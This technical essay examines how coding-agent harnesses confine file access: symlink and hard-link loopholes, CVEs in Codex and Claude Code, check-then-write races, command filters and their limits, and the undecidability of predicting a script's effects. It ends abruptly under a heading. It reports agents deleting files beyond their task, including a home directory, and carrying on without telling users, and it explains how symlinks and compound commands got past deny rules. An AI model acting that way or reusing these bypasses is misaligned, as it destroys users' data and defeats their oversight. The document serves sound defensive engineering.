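Programmers have mishandled ".." for decades. O'Keefe (1989), in *Symlinks and ..*, described a program that deleted each directory name together with the ".." after it. On that system, /tip/ok led to /mount/mullauna/tip/ok. The program therefore changed /tip/ok/../../vmunix to /vmunix, while everything else on the system resolved it to /mount/mullauna/vmunix.

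Pike (2000), in *Lexical File Names in Plan 9 or Getting Dot-Dot Right*, blamed symlinks for giving one file several valid path names, and observed that some shells try to hide this but the kernel does not. In such a shell, an agent that changes into "shared" and then goes up one level returns to /work/app, but if it passes shared/.. to another program, that program ends up in /data. According to a project page for the NetBSD operating system, developers still disagree about whether the kernel's behaviour is a bug. Either way, a checker must resolve paths as the kernel does, because the kernel opens the file.

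### Codex moves the applier into the sandbox

The obvious fix is for the checker to resolve links before comparing paths. UT Austin's slides include a short function that resolves the permitted directory's path, joins the requested path to it, resolves the result and raises an error if it lies outside the directory. In their example, the function rejects exports/latest, which appears to be in /repo but is a symlink to /private/payroll. With a further comparison for carve-outs, this method would correctly handle both symlinks in the example project. It would still accept notes.txt, because that path contains no symlinks to resolve.

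OpenAI considered this repair for Codex in July 2025 and decided that it wasn't enough. Until then, Codex had applied patches in its own process, outside any sandbox, so its check of the listed paths was the only safeguard when it applied a patch without asking. In pull request 1705, OpenAI acknowledged that links created a loophole in this check.

Codex could have closed the loophole for symlinks by tracing each link and checking whether its target was writable too, but a hard link has no target to trace. The inode records how many names a file has but doesn't list them, so Codex could have detected that other names existed but not where they were. To find them, even for a one-line edit, it would have had to search the filesystem, possibly every directory, for other entries with the same inode number. OpenAI called this search "potentially expensive".

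Even a complete search would not have been reliable, because another process could change a symlink or hard link after Codex had checked it and before Codex wrote the file. OpenAI gave this race as the reason the approach was "not robust".

OpenAI therefore stopped relying on the check to confine writes. Instead, Codex started a second copy of itself just to apply the patch, and ran that copy under the sandbox the user had chosen for shell commands. Codex still used the list of paths to help decide whether to ask the user, but the list no longer had to account for links correctly. If the second copy tried to write to shared/plan.txt, the operating system would follow the link and refuse the write because the sandbox didn't allow changes to the linked file.

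This design depends on the sandbox stopping writes through links. OpenAI tested it with a small script on macOS and Linux, and admitted that the change deserved a proper automated test. The pull request reports success for symlinks but gives no separate result for hard links, although a comment in the script shows how to repeat the test with one. Hard links are also harder for a sandbox to handle. If a sandbox grants write access by directory, a hard link that already exists in a writable directory is just another file there.

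The automated tests came later. Vaughan's *GhostApproval and the Symlink Trust Boundary* (2026) reports that Codex's tests have verified since May 2026 that a patch can't write through a symlink to a file outside the workspace. By then OpenAI had also replaced the second copy of Codex. *Route apply_patch through the environment filesystem*, by starr-openai, explains that the April 2026 change that sent patches through the filesystem of the agent's environment added its own sandbox tests.

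OpenAI's *codex-exec-server* (2026) includes a fix for a fault in version 0.121 that made ordinary edits fail inside the sandbox. When an edit failed, Codex offered to retry it without the sandbox. This was a security problem as well as a nuisance, because people who see that offer after every harmless edit will probably get used to accepting it.

The security company JFrog published CVE-2025-55345 on 13 August 2025, two weeks after pull request 1705. According to GCVE (2025), Codex versions before 0.12.0 followed symlinks out of the permitted directory in workspace-write mode. An attacker could use a malicious project to overwrite arbitrary files and potentially run code. OSV's *CVE-2025-55345* (2025) rates the severity at 8.8 out of 10.

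The GCVE record links to pull request 1705 as the patch, but the pull request doesn't mention JFrog or the CVE. The record's title places the flaw in the "workspace-write sandbox", but according to OpenAI, the sandbox had not failed because the old code applied patches without using it.

### Deny rules and a confused deputy

Claude Code's built-in file tools run outside its sandbox, so they rely on the harness's rules to handle links. Anthropic needed more than one attempt to handle them correctly. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59829* (October 2025) describes deny rules that ignored symlinks. If a user denied Claude Code access to a file but the agent could reach a symlink to it, the agent could access the file through the link. NVD's *CVE-2025-59829 Detail* lists versions below 1.0.120 as affected.

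A similar gap turned up four months later. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026), Claude Code did not strictly enforce deny rules when it reached files through symlinks, so it could read a file the user had explicitly denied. Version 2.1.7 fixed this. The two advisories have almost the same wording, and neither explains what the first fix did not cover.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-39861* (2026) describes a flaw that needed two processes. Claude Code's sandbox allowed a command inside it to create a symlink to a place outside the workspace. The command still couldn't write there, but Claude Code's own process ran outside the sandbox. When that process later wrote to a path that passed through the link, it followed the link and wrote outside the workspace without asking the user. GitLab gives the flaw the maximum severity of 10, although reliable exploitation required an attacker to get untrusted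 text into the model's context. Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.64.

Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy: it has more authority than the requester and is led to use that authority on the requester's behalf. In Claude Code, the sandboxed command had little authority, while the harness had all of the user's. When the harness acted on a name in the workspace, it used its own permissions to write to a file that the command could not have written to.

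Pull request 1705 avoids this problem in Codex by running the patch applier in the same sandbox as the shell. The applier can still follow a misleading link, but it can do no more than the shell could have done. A legitimate edit outside the writable area therefore fails until the user grants an exception, whereas an unsandboxed edit tool can request approval and then write.

Anthropic has kept its tools outside the sandbox and made the rules stricter. As of late November 2026, its documentation describes a check of both the path the model requested and the file it resolves to. An allow rule applies only if it matches both, and a deny rule applies if it matches either. In the example project, a deny rule for .git would therefore stop an edit to history/config, and an allow rule for the workspace would not cover shared/plan.txt. It makes sense to require more for an allow rule because a mistaken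 approval may result in a lost file, which is worse than the extra prompt that a mistaken refusal usually causes.

The path in a rule can also contain a link. On a Mac, /etc is a link to /private/etc, and a user who denies /etc presumably means to block the files in it, whatever path is used to reach them. Before version 2.1.268, a deny rule written with such a link did not apply to a path that gave the real location. It now applies to both.

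The Edit and Write tools also refuse to write to a path that is itself a symlink, and direct the model to the link's target. The model then has to name the real file in a new call, which the harness can check in the usual way. If Claude Code can't work out where a path leads, for instance because links on it form a loop, its file tools refuse the operation. These checks apply to symlinks and directory junctions, a similar Windows feature, but not to a hard link like notes.txt, which has no second path for the harness to compare.

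### When resolving links blocks legitimate work

Resolving every path to its real location as early as possible, a natural response to these flaws, can stop people from working. This happened with Codex's writable roots. viyatb-oai (2026) explains in *fix(permissions): fix symlinked writable roots in sandbox permissions* that Codex replaced a symlinked root or working directory with its target too early, before the policy checks.

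Suppose Ana's project is stored in /mnt/disk2/app and she opens it through a symlink at /home/ana/app. Commands in the sandbox use the /home/ana path, but the policy lists only the /mnt/disk2 path. Shell commands and patches could then both fail in a directory where she has permitted writes.

Codex also needed the real location, because Bubblewrap can't make the directory available to a sandboxed process without it. Pull request 15981, which OpenAI merged on 10 April 2026, therefore kept both paths. The policy retains the logical path, which is the one the user and the sandboxed process see, and Bubblewrap receives the real path.

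The change had to treat carve-outs the same way. If a read-only directory is inside a symlinked root, Codex has to work out its real location and protect it there. New tests also check that if a link inside the workspace points outside it, following that link during sandbox setup doesn't make the target writable. The pull request closed two bug reports and was expected to resolve four others.

UT Austin's function resolves both the permitted directory and the requested path, which avoids the simplest form of this error. If it resolved only one of them, it would reject every file in a project that the user had opened through a link.

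### Races between the check and the write

Even if the harness resolves a path correctly, the result can be out of date by the time it uses the path. A time-of-check race occurs when the filesystem changes between the check and the use. For example, "shared" in /work/app might be an ordinary directory when the harness checks it and a symlink to /data/team when the harness writes. Such changes are quite likely with coding agents, even without an attacker, because a test runner, a background command or a second agent may be working in the same directory.

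Unix programmers knew this problem from setuid programs, which run with the permissions of their owner rather than those of the user who started them. Such a program sometimes needs to check whether that user could have opened a file. Since 1979, Unix has had a call for this, named access. The program calls access on a path and, if the check passes, calls open on the same path. The kernel carries out each call as one indivisible step, but not the two together, so the path may lead to another file by the time open runs.

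Dean and Hu (2004), in *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, proved that no arrangement of the existing calls could make this safe. Their theorem has three assumptions:

- The program can check the user's permission only through a path, not through a file it has already opened.
- No call that checks permission also returns an open file, or some other fixed identifier, in the same step.
- An attacker can win every race against the program.

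The proof treats the program as a sequence of permission checks and other calls. If the attacker wins every race, the path can lead to a permitted file during each check and to the same forbidden file during every other call, so repeating the checks never reveals an inconsistency. According to Dean and Hu, the result extends to any case where a program can't check something and acquire it in one step. A harness that approves a path and then opens it is one such case.

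Dean and Hu also proposed getting around the theorem by dropping its third assumption. The program would repeat the two calls k more times, checking each time that it had opened the same file. An attacker would then have to win at least 2k + 1 races. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability p, the whole attack would succeed with a probability of about p^(2k+1), which is one in a hundred trillion when p is one in a hundred and k is 3.

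Their measurements made the idea look promising. Even without extra rounds, their test program won the race against the ordinary pair of calls 14 times in a million attempts on a 500 MHz FreeBSD machine, and 1,316 times in a million on a Sun workstation from the early 1990s. But the next year, Borisov, Johnson and colleagues published a reply with the same main title, *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*. They broke both the scheme and a stronger randomised version, and concluded that privileged Unix programs must never use `access`.

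The theorem is unaffected, because it already assumed that the attacker wins. So a harness that checks a path twice, or just before the write, can make a race harder to win but can't rule it out. Anthropic states that when a Claude Code tool opens an approved file, it confirms that the path still resolves to the approved location. How much this protects depends on whether the tool checks the file it has already opened or only the path, which could change again.

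### Opening files through handles

Dean and Hu traced the cause to the link between a path and a file, which can change, whereas an inode stays the same. When a program opens a file, the kernel gives it a handle, called a file descriptor on Unix, that continues to refer to the same stored file even if someone renames it or redirects a link. A safe edit tool would open the file first, check what it had opened, and then read and write only through that handle. It must not empty the file while opening it, as programs often do when they replace a file's contents, because the damage would then come before the check.

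A handle to a single file doesn't show which directory the program went through to get there. For that, the program can hold a handle to the workspace directory and ask the kernel to open each path relative to it. Linux has had a suitable call, openat2, since version 5.6. According to Linux man-pages' *openat2(2)*, its main purpose is to let trusted programs restrict how the kernel resolves untrusted paths. The most relevant options are these:

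| Option | Effect | Result for shared/plan.txt | Result for history/config |
|---|---|---|---|
| RESOLVE_BENEATH | refuses a path if any step of its resolution leaves the directory | refuses | opens .git/config |
| RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS | refuses a path with a symlink anywhere in it | refuses | refuses |
| RESOLVE_IN_ROOT | treats the directory as the root of the disk, so links can't lead out of it | looks for /work/app/data/team/plan.txt | opens .git/config |

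These options make the check part of opening the file, so the program never relies on the result of an earlier check. With RESOLVE_BENEATH, a path may contain ".." as long as it stays below the directory. If the kernel can't verify that a ".." stayed inside, perhaps because another process was moving directories, it returns an error and the program can try again.

RESOLVE_BENEATH is enough for a workspace without carve-outs. It isn't enough in the example, because history/config resolves to a location that is inside the workspace but also inside the carve-out. RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS solves this by making the kernel refuse every symlink. The normalised text of a path then matches its location on disk, so the earlier component-by-component comparison can apply the carve-out correctly. An older option, O_NOFOLLOW, refuses a symlink only in the last component, so it would still follow "history"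 and "shared".

The manual recommends that programs make RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS configurable unless they use it for a specific security purpose, because symlinks are widely used and refusing them all can break working systems. A harness has such a purpose, but if a user's project links to a shared directory, edits made through that link would fail. The harness could instead resolve the link, ask about the real path, and open that path with symlinks refused. Claude Code does something close to this when it sends the model to a link's target.

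No openat2 option detects a hard link, since notes.txt is an ordinary entry under the workspace. After opening the file, a harness can quickly read from the handle how many names the file has. It can then ask the user about any file with more than one name, without searching for the others. A project full of pnpm's hard links would trigger many prompts. Alternatively, the harness can write the new text to a fresh file and rename it over notes.txt. This leaves /home/ana/notes.txt unchanged, but the two names no longer share their contents, which will annoy a user who linked them on purpose.

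The call is also specific to Linux. FreeBSD 13 has an option equivalent to RESOLVE_BENEATH. It replaced an earlier option that was ineffective because of a faulty implementation. A harness that also runs on macOS and Windows needs another method on those systems, which is one more reason to rely on a sandbox for the final decision on access.

### Which file does an approval prompt cover?

Anyone who answers an approval prompt needs to know which file the action would affect. In July 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz reported that several coding assistants' approval prompts showed a link's name but not its target (Mascellino, 2026, *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants*).

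The vendors disagreed about whether this was a flaw. Of the six Wiz contacted early in the year, Amazon, Google and Cursor treated it as a vulnerability and released fixes. Augment and Windsurf had acknowledged the reports but not released fixes when Mascellino wrote. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026), a bulletin of 23 June, includes Amazon's fix. OSV's *CVE-2026-12958* (2026) attributes the problem to missing symlink validation, which could allow writes outside the workspace.

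Anthropic disputed that Claude Code had a vulnerability. Forkast quotes the company as saying the case "falls outside our current threat model", because users must confirm that they trust a directory before they start a session in it. The user also approves the edit, and Anthropic considers that decision the user's responsibility.

This position is reasonable because people who trust a project usually run its build scripts and tests, which can do anything the user's account can do unless a sandbox stops them. A misleading link adds little to the power a malicious project already has over these users. *GhostApproval and the Coding-Agent Supply Chain*, by clinesec, calls the position coherent but criticises Anthropic for first disputing the report and passing responsibility to the user.

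Wiz treated it as an open design question whether a tool should protect its users from a deceptive workspace or leave that to their judgement. It advised vendors to resolve symlinks before asking for approval, and to flag any write that would land outside the project. The argument for this advice is that approval means little if the prompt doesn't show where the write will land. Someone who trusts a project enough to let an agent edit it hasn't agreed to a change in their home directory. The harness can look up the target immediately, whereas the user would have to inspect every link by hand before answering.

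Anthropic and Wiz are partly answering different questions. Anthropic's argument is about who bears responsibility when a user has trusted a malicious project, and reasonable people can disagree about that. For enforcing a filesystem policy, Wiz has the better case. The policy applies to the file actually being written, so if the prompt names a different file, the user hasn't approved that write, however much they trust the directory.

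Anthropic has moved towards Wiz's advice without accepting the label. Forkast reports that Claude Code gained a symlink warning in version 2.1.32, on 5 February 2026, months before the public dispute. According to the current documentation, Claude Code's acceptEdits mode, which normally approves edits automatically, doesn't approve a write that would pass through a symlinked directory and land outside the working directories. In auto mode, Claude Code asks the user about such a write instead of sending it to the classifier, unless an allow rule already approves it. The prompt shows the path the write resolves to.

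Codex was not on Wiz's list of tools. Vaughan attributes this to its sandbox, which blocks a patch from writing through such a link before any prompt appears. That protection doesn't depend on the user reading a prompt carefully, but it applies only while the applier runs inside the sandbox. If the user agrees to rerun a failed edit outside the sandbox, protection again depends on the prompt identifying the right file.

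## Can the files that a shell command or script will change be read from its text?

A patch lists the files it changes in its header lines, but a command line has no such list. Arguments mean different things to different programs, and a program can open files that its arguments don't mention. Harnesses still read command lines before running them, to decide whether to ask the user and to find paths that the policy covers. The table shows how much can be learned this way from five commands in the example project.

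| Command | Paths in its text | Files it changes |
|---|---|---|
| `wc -l README.md` | README.md | none |
| `cp notes.txt copy.txt` | notes.txt, copy.txt | copy.txt |
| `sort names.txt > sorted.txt` | names.txt, sorted.txt | sorted.txt |
| `make` | none | whatever the project's build steps write |
| `python tools/release.py` | tools/release.py | whatever the script writes |

A harness can work out which files the first three will change if it knows that wc only counts, cp writes to its last argument and ">" sends output to a file. For the last two, that information is in other files.

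### Matching the text of a command

The simplest filters compare the start of a command with a rule. Google's *Policy engine* describes two kinds of rule for shell commands in Gemini CLI, a prefix and a regular expression, which is a notation for text patterns. Claude Code uses wildcards, so a rule for "npm test *" covers that command with any arguments. The space before the star limits "ls *" to the program ls. Without it, "ls*" also covers lsof, an unrelated program. Comparing paths by prefix causes the same problem, because /work/app also matches /work/app-old.

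Codex avoids that problem by comparing lists of arguments instead of characters. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, a rule with the words `gh`, `pr` and `view` matches any command that starts with exactly those three words, which display a proposed code change on GitHub. The rule doesn't match if an option comes between `pr` and `view`, even though the command does the same thing. A rule can include examples of commands that should and shouldn't match, and Codex checks these when it loads the rule.

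Zhong and colleagues counted about 4,700 lines of code for the vendor's default rules in Codex, 1,500 in Gemini CLI and 800 in OpenCode. With Copilot included, the average is nearly 40 lines per rule. A rule may be only a few words long, so most of this code presumably parses command lines and handles special cases.

### Splitting a line into commands

Parsing is necessary because one line can run several commands, and a filter that checked only the first would approve the rest too. Codex parses the line with a bash grammar and splits it only if it consists of plain words joined by simple operators such as "&&". It then checks each command separately and applies the strictest result. If the line contains a redirection, a variable, a wildcard or a loop, Codex treats the whole script as a single command, so a rule that allows "git add" doesn't approve a script that merely includes it.

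Claude Code tries to interpret more of the shell's syntax. It runs a compound command without asking only if every part is acceptable, and it applies deny and ask rules to any part, including commands nested inside a loop. It also checks the command inside certain wrappers, such as timeout, which runs another command with a time limit. As with links, allow rules are stricter than deny rules about when they match a command that starts by setting an environment variable. A deny rule matches whatever the variable is, but an allow rule matches only if the variable is on a list of safe ones.

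Claude Code asks the user when it can't fully parse a command, and always asks about commands longer than 10,000 characters. VS Code's filter parses zsh and fish commands with the bash grammar, which can miss differences in syntax, according to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*. The filter and the shell may therefore parse the same line differently, as a patch checker and the program that applies the patch can.

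Changes to the harness can also break the splitting of compound commands. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) cites a user's report from March 2026 that a regression made Claude Code check only the first part of some compound commands against the deny list.

### Lists of safe commands

Most harnesses run some commands without asking for approval because those commands only read. Claude Code's built-in list of such commands includes ls, cat, grep, find, wc, diff and the read-only forms of git. Under its "untrusted" approval setting, Codex automatically runs only read operations that are known to be safe.

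A program's name is rarely enough to put it on such a list. `find` normally lists files, but some of its options delete or write to them. `sort` normally prints its result but can also save it to a file. Claude Code therefore checks the options too. It also prompts the user for approval when such a program appears with an unquoted wildcard, because the shell replaces the wildcard with file names before the program starts, and a file name can look like an option.

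Other exceptions depend on the environment a command runs in. Changing directory and reading a project's history with git are both on the list, but Claude Code asks when one line does both and the directory actually changes. Git can run scripts called hooks that belong to the directory it runs in, so a git command that is harmless in one directory may run unknown code in another. Claude Code also asks before a command changes PATH, the variable that determines where the shell looks for programs, because the change can make a familiar name start a different program.

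Anthropic is still finding such cases. Claude Code 2.1.290 added a check on one way of writing the ps command, which lists running programs but can also reveal their environment variables. In auto mode, Claude Code drops users' allow rules for script interpreters and package managers' run commands, because these can execute any code. Anthropic calls this a best-effort measure and says no list of such commands will be complete.

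### Looking for paths in a command

A filter that recognises a program can also apply path rules to its arguments, as Claude Code does for redirections and for commands such as cat, head, tail, sed and tee. Under the example policy, a command that redirected its output into /work/app/.git would fail the same check as an edit there. If the target starts with "~" or contains a wildcard, Claude Code asks for approval, because the shell replaces that text before opening the file. It may also ask when the command changes directory first, since a relative path may then refer to a different file.

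Even a simple read can get past a check of the command's text. If the agent searches a whole directory with grep, the command doesn't name the files in it, so a rule that denies reading one of them doesn't apply.

GitHub's Copilot CLI splits the command into words and picks out those that look like paths. GitHub warns that this can miss paths inside complex shell constructs. The tool also expands only a few well-known variables, such as HOME, so it may identify the wrong path when a command uses a project's own variable. It resolves symlinks for files that exist but not for files the command will create.

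By default, VS Code asks the user about any write it detects outside the workspace, although Microsoft describes the detection as limited. VS Code can also ask before edits to sensitive files, but Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* warns that commands may still change those files.

### Why the text and the effect differ

Zhong and colleagues' first objection to filters was that many commands have the same effect. To put a new version number in README.md, an agent could substitute the text with sed, redirect new text into the file, copy a prepared file over it or run a few lines of Python. A rule that blocks one of these leaves the others available. Anyone who wants to protect README.md with deny rules has to think of every program that can write a file, including any the agent writes itself.

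This is mainly a problem for deny rules because, as with paths, failing to match a deny rule does more harm than failing to match an allow rule. A filter that allows a short list of commands and asks about everything else is therefore safer than one that denies a short list and allows the rest.

But allow rules have the other problem, which is that one command can have many effects. For example, "make" runs the build steps listed in a project's Makefile. The same command might write only to a build directory in one project, but also copy the finished program to a directory shared by several projects in another.

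This can happen within one project. Suppose the release script, tools/release.py, writes a change log to a path it reads from a settings file, release.toml. The path is docs/changes.md, so the script writes inside /work/app. Later a colleague moves the documentation and changes the path to ../site/changes.md. The script now writes to /work/site, which the example policy forbids, although neither the command nor the script has changed. A user who chose "don't ask again" for this command would see no prompt.

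In this case, a harness could find the right path by reading the script and then the settings file, if it read the settings just before the script did. A longer script might build the path from the date, a variable or a server's reply, and computability theory limits what any program can predict about another.

### What 290 reports of misuse show

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, dating from February 2024 to March 2026, in which agents misused their access to files or a flaw would have let them. Of these, 205 were GitHub issues, 31 came from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blog posts and 11 from the US National Vulnerability Database. They left out duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

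The reports cover 13 harnesses, with 97 about Claude Code, 61 about Codex, 37 about Cursor, 32 about Gemini, 28 about Copilot and 35 about eight others. Across all harnesses, 158 reports describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a weakness without a demonstrated impact.

The researchers analysed 100 of the 290 reports by hand and defined a set of labels. An AI agent then labelled all 290. The researchers compared its labels with their own for the first 100, reviewed the rest by hand and refined the definitions as they went. A report could have several causes, so the counts below overlap.

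| Cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| **The model** | **168** |
| Wrong action | 130 |
| Didn't follow the user's instructions | 56 |
| Followed instructions planted by an attacker | 21 |
| **The harness** | **218** |
| A safeguard failed | 147 |
| – The shell went round rules on built-in tools | 77 |
| – A filter was blind to a command's effects | 52 |
| – A sandbox fitted the work badly | 41 |
| A fixed policy was too loose or too strict | 130 |
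| **The user** | **105** |
| Had approved everything in advance | 80 |
| Saw an uninformative approval prompt | 31 |

In the largest group of safeguard failures, 77 reports, the path rules didn't cover the shell, so the quality of the filters made no difference. The 52 reports about filters include both of the problems described above. The 41 reports about sandboxes include tests and builds that couldn't run inside a sandbox, and damage to project files that the sandbox had left writable.

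Most harmful actions began as ordinary mistakes. Agents deleted files that they were supposed to archive or rename, and one that should have deleted only its own files deleted all of the project's code. In another report, an agent tried to delete a file whose name was a single tilde. It didn't escape the tilde, so the shell expanded it to the path of the user's home directory, which the agent then deleted. A filter that treated the tilde as a file name would also have misidentified what the command would delete.

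Zhong and colleagues also recorded the consequences in the 207 reports of harm or a demonstrated attack, excluding unknown cases from each count. Unwanted writes made up 44%, deletions 39% and leaked secrets 17%. The harm reached beyond the project in 42%, and the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68%. Of the losses, 40% were at least partly permanent.

These figures count reports, so they don't measure how often each failure happens. People report a deleted home directory much more readily than an unwanted edit that they reversed in a minute, and hardly anyone reports a filter that worked. The number of reports about each harness also depends on how many people use it and where they complain, so the figures can't show that Claude Code is more dangerous than Copilot. They do show that each kind of failure happens to real users, so it is hard to argue that effect-blind filters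 are only a theoretical problem.

The reports are also getting old. Claude Code added its checks on tee and input redirections in much later versions than the one Zhong and colleagues tested. The checks might have prevented some of the cases they found, but wouldn't have helped with a script that opens its own files.

### Approving a command whose effects are hidden

Asking the user is the usual fallback when a filter can't judge a command. The 31 reports of uninformative prompts include long chains of commands that few people could follow, but short commands can be just as uninformative. A request to run a Python setup script looks routine, but approving it allows all of the code in the script to run. Zhou and colleagues argue that commands are the wrong thing to ask people about, because people usually think in terms of files, such as letting an agent change anything in one directory.

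Approval can also cover more than the user saw. If a Copilot CLI user approves deleting one file with rm and extends that approval to the rest of the session, it covers every later use of rm in that session. VS Code lets the user approve either the exact command or a prefix, which also covers other arguments. Claude Code saves a separate rule for each part of a compound command that needs one, and omits the "don't ask again" option if the prompt can't show everything the option would allow.

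Zhong and colleagues tested how agents deal with hidden effects. They prepared 11 tiny projects, of 10 to 41 lines of code, and gave the agent a routine job in each, such as running a build or a linter, a program that checks code for likely mistakes. The command for the job also did damage, for example by deleting source files. Three projects used a single readable script, three used a Makefile that called a script, two had longer chains and three used compiled programs without their source code. (The researchers used the same projects to test YoloFS, their own filesystem for holding changes back until the user has reviewed them.)

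Claude Code and Copilot each let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 projects. In the remaining one, they examined the program or its scripts first, noticed the problem and asked the user. Gemini CLI let it happen in nine and failed to run the command in the other two. Codex tried each command in its sandbox, hit a restriction and asked to run it outside. Its request showed the user the command but not the damage it would do, so Zhong and colleagues didn't count this as a success.

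The single readable scripts are the most informative part of this test, because anyone who opened one could have seen what it would delete. Three of the four agents still ran all three scripts without stopping, because nothing in the process made them read the scripts first. The models were from early 2026, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, and current ones may well check more often.

In Cursor's Auto-review mode, the recommended default since May 2026, commands on the user's allowlist run immediately, and others run in the sandbox where possible. A small classifier model, comparable to the one in Claude Code's auto mode, reviews the rest. It can open and search files on the user's computer, so it can read a script before deciding whether to let it run. This would probably catch a script that obviously deletes source files. But Cursor's *Run Modes* warns that the classifier can allow a call the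 user would have blocked, and reading a compiled program is much harder than reading a script.

### What filters are good for

Filters need no special support from the operating system and add little delay. They check a command before it runs, which is the best time to stop a deletion. Many of the mistakes in the 290 reports involved well-known commands in their usual form, and a rule that requires confirmation for every `rm` will catch a good number of them. The user will at least know from the prompt that the agent is about to delete something.

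OpenAI (2026) describes how its own staff use command rules. Routine commands that only inspect things, such as viewing a proposed change or reading a server's logs, run outside the sandbox without approval, and rules can block specific dangerous commands or force a review of them. Without such rules, engineers would have to approve each harmless request, and people who answer hundreds of prompts tend to stop reading them. In the study, 80 reports involved users who had approved everything in advance.

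Microsoft calls VS Code's automatic approval of terminal commands "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary", and Cursor describes its run modes in similar terms. According to UT Austin's slides, patterns that deny commands guard against accidents but not against deliberate evasion through a subprocess.

A filter can therefore safely allow a short list of simple commands if it checks their arguments and prompts for approval of everything else. It can't guarantee that a particular file stays unchanged once the agent is allowed to run make, a test suite or a script. Under the example policy, no rule about command text can both allow release.py to run and ensure that it doesn't change /work/app/.git.

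This makes filters more useful for deciding when to interrupt the user than for deciding what a command may access. Codex's command rules, for example, govern only what may run outside the sandbox. In VS Code's Copilot sessions, a command that runs in the sandbox can skip the user's approval rules, including rules that would normally require a prompt.

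## Can static extraction of affected files be made sound?

A command filter can't tell where release.py will write, because the path is in a settings file. A more thorough extractor could read both the script and its settings. Whether a policy could rely on such an extractor depends on what the extractor must guarantee.

### The definition of soundness

Let a be an action, such as a patch or a command line, and let s be the state of the filesystem when the action runs, including every file, directory and link. W(a, s) is the set of files that the action writes if it runs in that state, where writing includes creating, deleting and renaming. The extractor receives the action before it runs and returns a set of files, E(a). The extraction is sound if

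W(a, s) ⊆ E(a) for every action a and every state s that the stated assumptions allow.

The list must therefore include every file that the action writes, though it may also include others. If a harness approves an action only when E(a) contains no forbidden file, it will never approve a forbidden write, as long as the assumptions hold. The same definition works for reads.

A claim that an extractor is sound means little without its assumptions, because they determine which paths it must list. Suppose a release script writes its change log to docs/changes.md or ../site/changes.md, depending on release.toml. If the assumptions allow any text in release.toml, a sound list must include every path that someone could put there, which is nearly the whole disk. If they rule out changes to release.toml, the extractor can read the file and list a single path for the change log.

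Soundness alone is easy to achieve. An extractor that returns "any file" for every action is sound, because it can't miss a write. It is also useless, because the harness would have to block or ask about every action, even a command that only counts lines. An extractor that always returns an empty list raises no false alarms but misses every write. The practical question is whether an extractor can be both sound and precise, meaning it lists few files that the action can't affect.

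*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) uses the same kind of definition for skills, which are bundles of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular job. The analysis of a script must return a superset of its possible effects, and the value "top" stands for any effect. Metere adds that the set of effects is finite and computable for mainstream scripting languages. That may be true of a superset, but it can't be true of the exact set for every script.

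### Why no extractor can be exact for every program

Suppose a procedure D correctly determines, in finite time, whether any given program will write to /work/app/.git/config. The following steps would use D to solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever finishes.

1. Take any program P and any input x for it.
2. Construct a new program Q, which first simulates P on x in memory, without touching any file. If the simulation finishes, Q writes one line to /work/app/.git/config.
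3. If P finishes on x, Q reaches its last step and writes to the file. If P runs forever, Q never reaches that step and the file stays as it was.
4. D's answer about Q therefore also settles whether P finishes on x.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can settle this for every program and input. The usual proof assumes that such a procedure exists, then constructs a program that runs the procedure on its own text and does the opposite of the procedure's answer. So D can't exist either. Knowing the exact state of the disk doesn't help, because the difficulty lies in P's computation, which never uses the disk.

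Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider (2006) reach the same result with a similar example in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*. Their policy forbids a program from writing to the boot sector, the part of a disk that a computer starts from. Checking in advance that an arbitrary program will never write there is equivalent to the halting problem.

Rice's theorem, published by Henry Gordon Rice in 1953, generalises the result. Every non-trivial property of what programs compute is undecidable, meaning no procedure can correctly decide it for every program. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. The theorem doesn't cover properties that depend on a program's wording or speed. If the files a program changes count as part of its result, the theorem covers "changes .git/config", "changes only files in /work/app" and "changes nothing". Asking a different question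 about a program's effects on files therefore doesn't avoid the problem.

The theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text, so a filter can easily decide whether a script contains the word ".git". Some questions with a time limit are also decidable. Hamlen and colleagues give the example of whether a program finishes within 100 steps. The program can read at most 100 symbols of input in that time, so a checker can try every such input and count the steps.

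The finite memory of real computers gives no practical way to build D. A program on such a machine must eventually finish or return to an earlier state, and a checker could in theory detect the repetition, but even one kilobyte of memory has about 10^2466 possible states.

The proof implies that any sound extractor that always returns an answer must list .git/config for some programs that never write to it, because without such false alarms it would be D. Better engineering can make the false alarms rarer but can't eliminate them.

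However, the proof applies only to a procedure that answers exactly for every program. An extractor can give a conservative answer and accept some false alarms. It can also refuse to judge a program it doesn't understand, which has the same effect on the policy as answering "any file". Or the harness can accept actions only in a language too limited to express the difficult programs. Hamlen and colleagues illustrate the conservative approach with a checker that must ensure programs finish. It could accept only programs that finish within 100 steps, but it would then wrongly reject every program that finishes in 101.

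### Patches are simple enough

The apply_patch format is a limited language with no loops or variables. A patch can't compute a path, so every path it uses is in a header.

The extraction is sound under the four conditions given earlier: the format is closed, the checker reads every field that contains a path, and the checker and applier parse the patch the same way and use the same working directory. The applier then attempts only operations that the checker has read. The state of the disk determines which parent directories are missing, but otherwise it can only make an operation fail, which leads to fewer writes. The patch therefore writes only to the listed paths and their missing parents, whatever the state of the disk. The list is also precise, because its only extra entries come from operations that fail or never run.

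This argument is about names, but W(a, s) is a set of files, so it also needs assumptions about the disk. Every link on the listed paths must lead to the same place during the write as during the check, so neither another process (the time-of-check race) nor the patch itself can be allowed to change where a link leads. No listed file may have a second hard-link name that the policy treats differently. A patch in Git's format can create symlinks, so a sound checker for that format must refuse them or account for them in the order the patch creates them.

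Undecidability doesn't affect patches, because none of these assumptions is about computation. But the checker can't verify the assumptions from the patch, so it made sense for OpenAI to run the applier in a sandbox even though Codex already had a complete list of names.

### What happened when researchers analysed shell scripts

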